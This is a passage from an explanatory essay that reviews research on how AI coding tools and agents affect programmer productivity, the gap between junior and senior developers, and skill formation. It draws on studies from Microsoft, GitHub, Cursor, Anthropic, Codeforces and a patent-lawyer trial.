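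Time had become harder to measure because some developers worked on another task while an agent was busy, and found it difficult to say how long each one had taken. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, so comparing times alone could mislead.

Neither of METR's trials included a comparison group of juniors, so the results don't show whether AI narrows the gap. The trials are sometimes cited as evidence that it does, on the grounds that AI does little for experts. Developers in the second trial had a median of ten years' experience, and the new recruits differed from the returning ones mainly in their projects, which included smaller and newer ones. A junior working on the first trial's tasks might have saved time because there was so much about the code that they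 didn't know, which would have narrowed the gap. But they might also have lost far more than 19% by accepting wrong code that an expert would have spotted, which would have widened it.

### What happens when the studies are combined

In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity, including the Copilot experiment, the three company experiments and METR's first trial. The studies measured different things, such as minutes and commits, so the team converted each result to Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between the averages with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a small correction for studies with few participants.

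Overall, *g* was 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If results follow a bell curve, the average result with AI would be better than about 63% of results without it. The effect depended heavily on where the study took place:

| Setting | Studies | Hedges' *g* | Share of results without AI that the average result with AI would beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | 77% |
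| Companies | 3 | 0.19 | 58% |
| Open-source projects | 4 | 0.01 | 50% |

Only the laboratory effect was statistically significant. Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained, like the JavaScript web server, while real projects involve old code and other people. Study quality may also matter. Studies with a higher risk of bias had an average effect of 0.50, compared with 0.08 for the rest, although that difference could be due to chance.

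Maier and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on participants' experience level and found no significant difference (p = 0.138). This is weak evidence against the idea that AI helps beginners more, because the team had only 16 estimates and warned that these might be too few to detect a real difference. They also used broad categories, comparing students, experienced developers and mixed groups, and counted anyone who worked for an organisation or contributed to open-source projects as experienced. A new graduate at Microsoft and a principal engineer would both be in the experienced group, so the test couldn't detect the difference between juniors and seniors that Cui and colleagues were looking for.

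The participants' level also varied with the setting. Under these definitions, the company and open-source studies had experienced participants, while the students were in laboratories. If students in laboratories gain more than professionals at work, the reason could be their inexperience or that their tasks are easier for AI.

The meta-analysis found no rise in the productivity effect across studies published between 2022 and 2025, even though the models improved greatly. But the most common tool in the studies was Copilot, often in its early versions, and the search for studies ended in December 2025. The result is therefore weak evidence about the agents that programmers use now.

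A separate analysis of ten studies with 1,069 school and university students compared the exam results of those who learned programming with AI and those who learned without it. The average effect was small and not statistically significant (*g* = 0.14, interval −0.18 to 0.47), but it combined two kinds of exam. When students could also use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it did much better (*g* = 0.76). When they had to work without it, the two groups did about equally well (*g* = −0.06).

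## Evidence that AI tools widen the gap in output

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, found that experienced developers produced more when they used AI, while early-career developers showed no significant gain. This contrasts with the results of Cui and colleagues at Microsoft. The study covered 160,097 developers on GitHub, far more than the early Copilot experiments, but the researchers had to work out which parts of the public code an AI wrote. In the early experiments, employers or researchers decided who got Copilot, so they could compare people with and without it.

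### AI-written functions on GitHub

The team collected human-written Python functions from 2018, before AI models could write useful code, and added some later ones because programming styles change. To get AI-written functions that did similar jobs, they had one language model describe each human function in English and another write a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Given one function of each kind, the classifier would pick out the AI-written one about 96% of the time.

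Daniotti and colleagues applied the classifier to 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. American developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for those who had been there longest.

Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing each American developer's commits in different quarters, allowing for trends that affected everybody. Moving from no AI use to the average rate of 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. Senior developers accounted for the whole effect, with a rise of 6.2%. AI use was also associated with trying new combinations of libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or querying a database. The team took this as a sign that AI helps people move into unfamiliar kinds of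 programming, but again only senior developers seemed to benefit.

At Microsoft, juniors' larger percentage gains could shrink the ratio of senior to junior output while still widening the absolute difference. The GitHub result is less ambiguous, because if senior developers commit more to begin with and also gain a larger percentage, the gap widens on both measures. Newcomers' heavier use could offset some of this. If the effect grows in proportion to use, a newcomer at 37% would gain as much as a veteran at 27%, even if the same amount of use helped the newcomer only about three-quarters as much.

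The contrast between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because an effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist. Suppose the estimated gain were 6% for seniors, with a margin of error of 3 points, and 2% for juniors, with a margin of 4. Only the seniors' gain would be significant, but the 4-point difference between the groups would have a margin of 5, so it could be due to chance.

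Classifier errors add to the problem. Daniotti and colleagues note that these errors pull their estimates towards zero, and that correcting for them raises the estimates substantially. If early-career developers write fewer functions each quarter, the classifier has less code from which to judge their AI use. The estimate for early-career developers might then shrink more than the estimate for senior developers, even if AI helped both groups equally.

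Daniotti and colleagues also counted commits without judging the code, and they left AI's effect on quality to future research. AI use wasn't randomly assigned, either. Starting a new project may lead a developer to use AI, try new libraries and commit more often. Comparing people with themselves over time removes lasting differences between individuals, but it can't rule out temporary causes such as a new project.

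Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. To support this, they cite a study by Hoffmann, Nagle and colleagues in which AI let senior developers spend less time on coordination and more on coding. But MIT Sloan reported in an article on Nagle's research that coding time rose most among less experienced developers. Extra coding time therefore seems a poor explanation of why seniors would gain more.

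The GitHub study's data end in 2024, shortly before agents such as Claude Code appeared, so it mainly covers autocomplete and chat. It can't show what happened once programmers began handing whole tasks to agents.

### Who accepts an agent's work

Cursor released a coding agent in its editor in November 2024. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied its use with data from 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that Sarkar estimated the effect on output by comparing 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that didn't. Sarkar measured how much more weekly merges rose in the first group than in the second once the agent became the default.

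The newsletter reports a 39% increase. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) gives both 39% and "more than a quarter" without reconciling them, so the exact size is uncertain. With only eight organisations for comparison, a quiet month at one or two of them could also change the estimate. The additional code does not seem to have been written carelessly, because the share of merges that developers had to reverse did not change significantly over the next six months and the share of bug fixes fell.

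These figures cover whole organisations, so they can't show whether experienced programmers produced most of the additional code. Sarkar addressed that question by measuring how often people accepted the agent's code. People with 6.6 more years of work experience had a 6% higher acceptance rate. If a newer programmer accepted 50 of every 100 changes, a colleague with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53. The pattern held after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority.

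With autocomplete, less experienced programmers had accepted more. The pattern probably differs because the two tools need different things from the programmer. Autocomplete helps someone who is already writing code. A junior at the online shop who can't remember how to check for a blank address may take the suggested line, while a senior who knows the check gains little from it and may prefer to write it another way. An agent needs a description of the task before it starts. The senior can specify that customers may change an address only until the warehouse prints its labels at four o'clock, and can then use most of what the agent produces. A junior who asks only for an address form may have to throw the result away.

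Sarkar's analysis of 77,024 messages to the agent gives this explanation some support. For each additional 6.6 years of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and 0.8 points less likely to ask the agent to explain code. People who planned first also accepted more of the agent's work. But these differences are small, and people who plan may be more careful in other ways or pick tasks that suit an agent.

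The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of judgement, because it can be high when someone gives good instructions or when they don't check the code carefully. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. The designers may have asked for simpler changes, such as a new button, or missed faults that an engineer would have caught. Either explanation could also apply to some of the experienced programmers.

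Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, drew a stronger conclusion in Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025). He described the finding as a surprise and said that "senior engineers actually were more effective in using the tools". Cursor sells the agent, so it benefits from evidence that experts value it. Its president, Oskar Schulz, was more cautious and said on the company's blog that no single metric yet captures AI's effect on software engineering, as LeadDev reported.

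Sarkar's results on experience also come from an early agent. A later study by Sarkar and Cursor followed 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, when much better models came out. Melas-Kyriazi, describing the study for Cursor, reported that the average number of messages per user rose by 44%. The advantage of experience could grow or shrink as people hand over more kinds of work to agents.

### Core contributors and unchecked merges

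Open-source projects keep records of how carefully people check an agent's work. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that developers had produced with agents by August 2025. They ranked developers by the share of a project's pull requests they had written or reviewed, and classed roughly the top fifth as core developers and the rest as peripheral.

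| | Peripheral developers | Core developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 1,311 | 390 |
| Agent pull requests per developer, average | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| Accepted | 72% | 73% |
| Accepted ones that reached the main version | 78% | 86% |
| Accepted ones that a developer had edited | 24% | 28% |
| Merged after passing all automated checks | 43% | 51% |
| Merged without any automated checks | 19% | 11% |

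The automated checks run a project's tests and look for other problems whenever someone proposes a change. The last two rows cover only changes where the same person gave the agent the task and merged the result.

Peripheral developers averaged 4.4 accepted agent-written pull requests each, compared with 2.7 for core developers. A small group of heavy users accounts for this difference, since the median developer in both groups had two pull requests, accepted or not. Peripheral developers were also nearly twice as likely to merge without checks. In a count of merged pull requests, a contributor who never runs the tests looks more productive than one who spends an afternoon fixing a failure. Counting unchecked work can therefore make the output gap look narrower than it is.

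One of the study's examples shows what the additional care involves. A core developer asked Copilot to make a program remember which view the user had chosen. The change worked but failed a formatting check. The developer corrected the formatting, tidied up Copilot's tests and merged the change once every check passed. In another project, a peripheral developer told Copilot several times that its tests were failing, and eventually accepted the work with two checks still failing.

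These examples don't show that peripheral developers are careless. Some projects have few or no automated checks, and the two groups may work in different kinds of project, since it is easier to account for a large share of the pull requests in a small project than in one with hundreds of contributors. Core developers also used agents for different tasks, with testing and documentation making up 43% of their accepted agent work. Even among core developers, 17% of merges had failed at least some checks.

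Cynthia and colleagues also measured familiarity with one project rather than general skill, so a highly skilled engineer submitting a first change to a project would count as peripheral.

People often merge agents' changes too quickly to check them much. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 changes in which agents tried to make software run faster or use fewer resources. Of the 306 changes that people merged after running the agent themselves, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those had no written comment from a person. When the researchers re-ran changes that projects had rejected, most of the claimed improvements failed. Accepted changes may have been better, but people who merged within an hour without commenting left no record of measuring them. Counts of merged pull requests, which Cui and colleagues used for autocomplete and Sarkar for agents, may therefore be a weaker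 measure of useful output now that agents write much of the code.

### Task expertise in Claude Code

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions grouped people by how well they understood the task, which a model rated from the transcript on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model also judged from the same transcript whether the person had achieved their goal. A session counted as a verified success only if it also contained at least one concrete sign of success, such as a commit that matched the work, passing tests or a user's confirmation that the result was right.

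| Outcome | Novice | Higher levels of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

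Trouble here means clear evidence that something had gone wrong, such as an error, a failed test or an annoyed user. To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work on the same subject, with a similar estimated value. It also separated people in software jobs from everyone else.

Most of the benefit of expertise comes from reaching competence. Verified success rises by at least 13 points between novice and intermediate, and by no more than 5 between intermediate and expert. Expert beginners, by Dietrich's account, stop just short of competence, so they miss most of this benefit if their understanding of the task is as limited as their technique. But an expert beginner who has handled the shop's orders for fifteen years may understand an address change very well, and would then count as an expert at that task despite writing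 poor code.

Anthropic's measure may understate the gain from mastery, which seems too small to fit the argument that judgement becomes more valuable as code becomes easier to produce. Anthropic measured whether people succeeded at what they had chosen to do, so an expert who finishes a difficult redesign and a competent programmer who finishes a simple form each count as one success. It compared tasks of similar value, but it estimated value from freelance job advertisements, which are a rough guide to difficulty. The measure also misses faults that appear months later, when mastery might matter more.

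The expertise rating and the success rating come from the same transcript, which may exaggerate the link between them. The expertise rating depends partly on who corrects whom. If Claude misunderstands an instruction, goes wrong and keeps asking what the user meant, the user may look less expert because the session went badly. Precise instructions also make success easier for a model to detect, because they state what the user wanted. Anthropic checked its ratings against automatic records, such as whether the code had changed, but that can't fully separate the user's expertise from how smoothly the session went. A rating based on the person's earlier sessions, or a test before the session, would give more independent evidence.

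Even a perfect rating would not measure what the same people could have done without Claude. Suppose novices working alone would have succeeded at 3% of these tasks and experts at 25%. With Claude Code, the rates are 15% and about 33%, so the gap would have narrowed from 22 points to 18, and the ratio from about 8 to about 2. Sarkar's acceptance rates and the figures on core developers also lack this baseline. They show that experienced people do better with agents, or check their work more, but not that agents widened the gap.

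Anthropic also found that Claude did far more work per prompt in expert sessions. A typical novice's prompt led Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Most of that difference seems to reflect the kind of work and other circumstances. After Anthropic adjusted for these, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more words, or about 41% more actions and 63% more words over the four steps from novice to expert. More words aren't necessarily better, and they take longer to read.

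A background in coding mattered much less than understanding the task. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to delegating. They may also be more likely to tell Claude that it has done what they asked, which counts as evidence of success.

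This comparison is imperfect too, because lawyers who use Claude Code are probably more technical than most lawyers and may attempt simpler programs than engineers do. A model also had to infer people's occupations, and it could do so in only about 70% of sessions. Still, the result suggests that a customer-service manager who knows exactly when the shop can still change an address may get further with an agent than a programmer who has never asked. Senior programmers don't necessarily have this kind of advantage.

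### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in so many ways that their results can disagree without any of them being wrong.

| Study | Tool | Outcome | Meaning of experience | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, at Microsoft | Autocomplete | Pull requests, commits and builds | Time at the company, or job level | Less experienced |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Mostly autocomplete and chat | Commits to public code | Career stage, with years on GitHub as a guide | More experienced |
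| Sarkar | Early agent | Acceptance of AI-written code | Years of work | More experienced |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Agents | Acceptance and checking | Share of a project's pull requests | About equal on acceptance, core developers on checking |
| Anthropic | Agent | Success of a session | Understanding of the task | Intermediate and above |

The change from autocomplete to agents could explain why Sarkar's results differ from those at Microsoft. Sarkar's comparison of the two kinds of tool comes closest to directly testing any of these explanations, but it measured acceptance, not output. Other studies that measured output with agents don't show senior developers gaining more. A study by He and colleagues found similar gains for ordinary, senior and staff engineers, and one by Demirer and colleagues found larger gains in commits among less active developers. Agents can't explain the disagreement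 between the Microsoft and GitHub studies, since nearly all the data in both come from before agents were common.

Results may also conflict because programmers had used different AI tools before. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared open-source projects that adopted agents with similar projects that hadn't. Output rose substantially only where an agent was the project's first visible AI tool. In projects that had already used AI in the code editor, the gains were small or soon faded. Juniors at Microsoft were more likely than seniors to try Copilot. At a firm with the same pattern, an agent introduced later might add less to juniors' output because the earlier tool had already provided some of the gains.

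Anthropic and Sarkar looked at successful sessions and accepted changes, while Cui and colleagues measured weekly output, which could explain why their conclusions differ. It doesn't explain the conflict over commits, where Cui and colleagues also had larger estimates for less experienced developers but Daniotti and colleagues found gains only among seniors. The setting may matter here, because public commits leave out most of what people do for their employers. A senior developer who finishes work early thanks to AI might spend the time on an open-source project, while a junior might take on another task at work, which wouldn't show up in the GitHub data.

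Differences in take-up are a less promising explanation, since less experienced people used AI more in both studies. Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect on developers who took up Copilot, and the estimates were still larger for the less experienced. Daniotti and colleagues measured how much of each person's code AI had written and found little evidence that the benefits appear only above a certain level of use. But neither study measured how well people used the tools, and a newcomer who accepts poor suggestions can have a very high rate of use.

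Cursor publishes figures on its "power users", whom it identifies by how much they use the AI. In June 2026, 81% of them used subagents, which are additional agents that take on parts of a task. These users could be veterans or ambitious juniors, so a gap between heavy and typical users isn't evidence about the gap between experienced and junior programmers.

Different definitions of experience may explain more of the conflict. A recent Microsoft hire with fifteen years on GitHub would count as a newcomer in Cui and colleagues' study but probably as senior in the GitHub study. If AI helps most when a skilled programmer has to work with unfamiliar code, that engineer's gains would support both findings. METR's first trial also fits this idea, because its developers were skilled but knew their projects so well that AI slowed them down. But the idea doesn't explain why Cui and colleagues also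 estimated larger gains for people in junior jobs, who presumably had less general skill.

Researchers have tested parts of this explanation. Sarkar adjusted for seniority and still found that years of work mattered, and Anthropic found that understanding the task mattered more than a background in coding. These tests measured acceptance and success, so they don't show whether general skill and familiarity affect output differently.

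The findings may also conflict less than the headlines suggest. The difference between juniors and seniors who used Copilot at Microsoft could be due to chance, and the same may be true of the GitHub study. Maier and colleagues found no significant effect of experience across studies. Much of this evidence is consistent with a small difference in either direction, or with no difference.

An experiment could separate the effect of skill from that of familiarity with the code by giving junior and senior programmers tasks in their own project and in one they had never seen, with and without an AI agent. Reviewers who didn't know which changes involved AI could judge the results, and again six months later. Recruitment would be difficult, as METR found in its second trial.

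## What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Counts of commits and merged changes don't measure what a programmer learned from making them. Suppose the online shop asks each of two juniors to stop customers from changing an address once the warehouse has printed the label. One pastes the ticket into an agent, sees the tests pass and opens a pull request. The other asks the agent how programs usually handle two simultaneous changes to the same order, writes the check, gets it wrong and asks for a hint about the failing test. The finished code could be identical, so a reviewer who saw only the pull requests couldn't tell which junior could write the check again without help.

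Yao calls these two ways of using AI the substitute mode and the complement mode. In substitute mode, AI replaces the effort of practice, while in complement mode the learner still does the work and uses AI for explanations, hints and checks. The effort matters more than who types the code, so a junior who lets an agent write the check and then works out why each line is there may still learn from it.

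Yao writes skill as z = L(e, a), where *e* is the effort a learner puts into practicing and *a* is how much they use AI. Yao assumes that AI makes effort more productive, but that a learner who makes no effort gains no skill, however much AI they use. A simple formula with these properties is z = e(1 + a). If *a* is 0.5, someone who puts in ten hours of effort gains 15 units of skill instead of 10. Someone who lets the AI take over half the work puts in five hours and gains 7.5. With these numbers, AI speeds up learning only for people who put in more than two-thirds of the effort they would have made without it. Most people presumably keep up their effort on some tasks and let AI take over others, so AI's average effect on learning could be positive or negative.

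### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

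The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Average scores were lower with AI at every level of coding experience, so even experienced programmers seemed to learn less about something new when they used it.

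The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The median was three errors per person without AI and one with it. Some errors were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation and never waiting for its result. Fixing those probably taught people what the quiz covered. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores.

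*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Renzella, 2026) tested whether such a gap lasts. In the University of New South Wales experiment, 55 undergraduates completed three introductory C tasks using either ChatGPT-4.5 or web search without generative AI.

| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
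| Share of the code that students attributed to themselves | 45% | 81% |

Both groups forgot very little over the two days, so the ChatGPT group seems to have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster. That group also reported a smaller rise in mental effort from task to task. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, connected the result to the supply of junior engineers. That goes well beyond what Renzella measured, which was how much students could recall after two days.

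### How people used the assistant

The averages in the Trio experiment hide large differences within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 people into six patterns:

| What the person did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
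| Repeatedly had the AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who kept handing their errors to the AI learned the least and took the longest. The seven who asked only about concepts made many errors but fixed them on their own, and scored about as well as people without AI. Only the two who had the AI write code and then asked questions about it did clearly better. So the experiment suggests that complement mode can avoid the loss, but gives hardly any evidence that people learn more that way than without AI.

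Participants also chose these patterns, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with, and might have scored well without an assistant. The developer Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questioned whether the study proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers had concluded. The study doesn't show that AI makes people slower. It's also uncertain whether they learn less at work, because the researchers paid a flat fee and told everyone to finish as fast as they could. Someone who expected to use Trio for the next three years might have asked more questions.

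### Choosing the tool for the learner

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by assigning tools at random, as Bastani and colleagues did with high-school mathematics students in an experiment that Yao describes. A standard ChatGPT interface raised grades on practice work by 48% but lowered grades on exams without AI by 17%. A tutor that gave hints instead of full solutions also raised practice grades, but didn't lower exam grades. Since students didn't choose their tool, this is better evidence that the kind of help matters, though it doesn't show that the tutor helped them learn more.

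Sometimes people do learn more with an ordinary assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later, and it was mainly among people who had asked for explanations. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, assistance lowered later unaided scores by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Such a mix of gains and losses could explain why Maier and colleagues found almost no average difference when students who had learned programming with AI took exams without it.

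In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur and colleagues had 54 students use AI to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Some got an agent that edited their files. The others got a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so these students had to do most of the work themselves. The students didn't know they would have to answer questions about their own code afterwards, mostly without looking at it.

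| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in it? | 59% | 96% |
| Which of these functions and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Unsurprisingly, people recognise code they wrote themselves. The result on understanding what each part is for matters more, because a programmer who doesn't know that will struggle to repair the code. But the agent group predicted the effects of a change about as well as the chatbot group, so they hadn't lost track of how their page behaved.

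The students then had 20 minutes to add another way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that two effects roughly cancelled out: starting from more complete code raised the agent group's scores by about 18 percentage points, but understanding that code less well lowered them by about 20. These estimates are rough, and the data are consistent with an overall advantage of up to 24 points for the agent group or up to 16 for the chatbot group. The calculation also assumes that students who understood their code were better at extending it only because they understood it.

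Reviewing the agent's work may have helped a little. The seven students who at least sometimes accepted its edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who at least sometimes let edits through by typing the next instruction. But the students who reviewed file by file also knew more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Code review alone may therefore be a poor substitute for writing code, at least for students.

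### Years of practice on Codeforces

Experiments that last an hour or two can't show what happens to people who practise with AI for years. Yao looked for evidence on Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice puzzles and enter contests that give them a rating. The site has no effective way to stop people from using AI. Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 and identified those who had also reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school pupils. Contestants have to qualify for these finals, where they are supervised in person and can't use AI.

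Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from three habits: solving more problems on the first attempt, making fewer attempts per solved problem, and retrying quickly less often after a failure. Someone who submits an AI's solution will often succeed at once. If it fails, they may struggle to fix code they didn't write, and so be less likely to retry quickly. Yao combined the three habits into a single score for AI-style practice.

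Among 5,283 active users who had not reached the finals, a score one standard deviation higher after ChatGPT's release was associated with a rating gain 18 points smaller, or about 6% of the average gain. Among 1,407 finalists, there was no clear link. For non-finalists who entered their first rated contest before 2019, the link was close to zero. It was strongest for those who started after Copilot's preview in June 2021, as we would expect if AI were responsible.

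Results at the ICPC finals suggested the opposite. Among the 67 contestants who started after Copilot's preview, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI style were on teams that solved more problems. Each standard deviation of shift was associated with only about 0.12 more problems, against an average of 4.8. This link narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), but it differed significantly from the link among contestants who started before 2019.

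Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI remove most people who have used it in substitute mode. If so, finalists are a misleading guide to how AI affects learners in general. Suppose 200 learners take a skill test scored out of 100, with a pass mark of 60. Of the 100 who practise without AI, half score 55 and half score 75. Of the 100 who practise with it, 70 delegate and score 40, while 30 ask for explanations and score 80.

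| | Practised without AI | Practised with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 100 | 65 | 52 |
| Number who qualify | 50 | 30 |
| Average of those who qualify | 75 | 80 |

Overall, the learners who used AI scored 13 points lower than those who didn't. Among finalists, they scored five points higher, so a coach who met only finalists would think that AI helped. Even the 30 successful AI users may not owe their scores to AI, since people who ask for explanations might have done well anyway. Expecting a contest without AI could also lead people to do more of the work themselves when they practise. Yao's data can't distinguish that effect from selection.

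Yao's two findings are not quite opposites, because the ratings result depends on how AI-like a person's practice was, while the ICPC result depends on how much it had changed. Outside the finals, people whose practice changed more did not have smaller rating gains. Finalists seemed unaffected by AI-style practice, but when Yao included less active users, it was associated with smaller rating gains among finalists too.

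More basically, the score may not detect AI use at all. Skill probably doesn't explain the score, since before AI, better programmers had slightly less AI-like habits. But these habits didn't change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. The difference in first-attempt success between users who had started after Copilot and the oldest group was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to supply a correct answer, and almost absent on the easiest ones. Yao accepts that a gradual change in habits unrelated to AI could also fit the data, such as newer users testing their code more carefully before submitting it.

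### Seniors and juniors after three months

An experiment with patent lawyers gives better evidence on who learns from AI at work. Autor (2025) registered the design in advance in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. Researchers would randomly choose about two-thirds of the lawyers, train them on a specialised AI tool and let them use it in their daily work, while the rest worked as before. Everyone would complete drafting tasks at the start and three months later, and raters who didn't know which lawyers had used AI would score the results. Google took part in the research and had a commercial interest in it. The lawyers' firms draft patents for Google, and according to the plan, the AI group was made larger partly because of Google's goals for attracting users.

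According to the newsletter The Signal, 133 lawyers at 11 American firms took part in the study. With the AI tool, the quality of their drafts was 0.34 standard deviations higher after ten days and 0.38 higher after ninety, and juniors gained the most. On a later task without AI, lawyers who had been using the tool outscored the others by 0.32 standard deviations on average, and seniors who had been using it outscored other seniors by 0.45. Yao reports that juniors showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or badly than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

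The tool therefore seems to have narrowed the gap between juniors and seniors in output while widening the gap in unaided skill, though the evidence for the widening is weaker. If seniors gained 0.45 and the overall gain was 0.32, juniors probably gained something too, unless seniors made up more than about 70% of the sample. The juniors' gain may have been too small or too variable to detect. How juniors' gains varied matters more than their average, since an average near zero could mean that none of them learned anything extra, or that half moved ahead and half fell behind.

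Autor and colleagues suggest that people may need a foundation of expertise before they can turn AI's help into lasting skill. A senior lawyer can compare the tool's suggestion with hundreds of patents they have drafted, while a junior has little to compare it with. The evidence from programming is mixed. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, whether they used the chatbot or the agent. In the Trio experiment, experienced developers also learned less with AI, but Trio was new to all of them, whereas the senior lawyers knew their field. Experience may therefore help people learn from AI only when it has given them knowledge of the subject. The lawyers also had training and three months of daily use, while the developers had at most 35 minutes.

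### If AI is always available

One student in the chatbot group saw that the restrictions helped people learn, but asked "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build the website. Most programmers can't write the machine code their computers run, and they manage well because another program reliably produces it. If AI becomes as dependable, knowing how to program without it may matter as little as knowing how to write machine code. Maier and colleagues found that students who had learned with AI did much better in exams where they could still use it. Most of the experiments that found harm took AI away before the test, which may seldom happen at work.

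The objection is convincing for anything a programmer can look up in seconds, such as the name of a function, so it weakens the results on recall, including Renzella's, more than the results on understanding. Shen and Tamkin anticipated part of the objection. They left code writing out of their quiz because a quick AI query or web search can fix a syntax mistake. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts instead, since people need these to check an AI's work.

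AI service outages and work too confidential to share with those services seem like minor problems, though people sometimes cite them as reasons to be able to program without AI. A programmer can usually wait for an outage to end, and a firm with secrets can run a model on its own computers.

A stronger reply is that AI can be available and still be wrong. Yao accepts that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but argues that people need expertise where the tools are weakest. Suppose an agent at the shop updates the customer's address but misses the warehouse's copy. The junior could ask the agent to look into it, but only if they suspected a problem. A second agent might find the mistake, and agents will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but people will then get less practice at finding the ones that remain.

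People who already have a skill may lose it too. Yao cites a study in which doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. Someone who thinks unaided skill matters less could argue that hospitals should leave the AI on. The study was also observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

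Being able to program without AI is useful at work mainly if it improves what people do with AI, and the experiments on programmers didn't test that directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, for instance, nobody could use the agent to extend their website, so the results don't show whether poor understanding would have mattered with the agent's help. Anthropic found that understanding the task mattered more in Claude Code sessions than a background in coding, which gives this objection some support.

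Even so, juniors who delegate most of their practice are relying on agents to become good enough at checking their own work before the juniors have to check it. METR's figures make that plausible. But if it doesn't happen, these juniors will need years to build the skill. Juniors who practised and turned out not to need the skill will have lost only some of the time AI could have saved them.

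## Whether AI tools produce expert beginners

A junior who lets an AI agent do most of the work may learn very little, but that alone doesn't make them an expert beginner. By Dietrich's definition, they must also believe they are already an expert and receive no feedback that corrects them. AI could affect these conditions differently. For example, a programmer might learn less with an agent but still know how little they understand.

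### Early success and stalled skill

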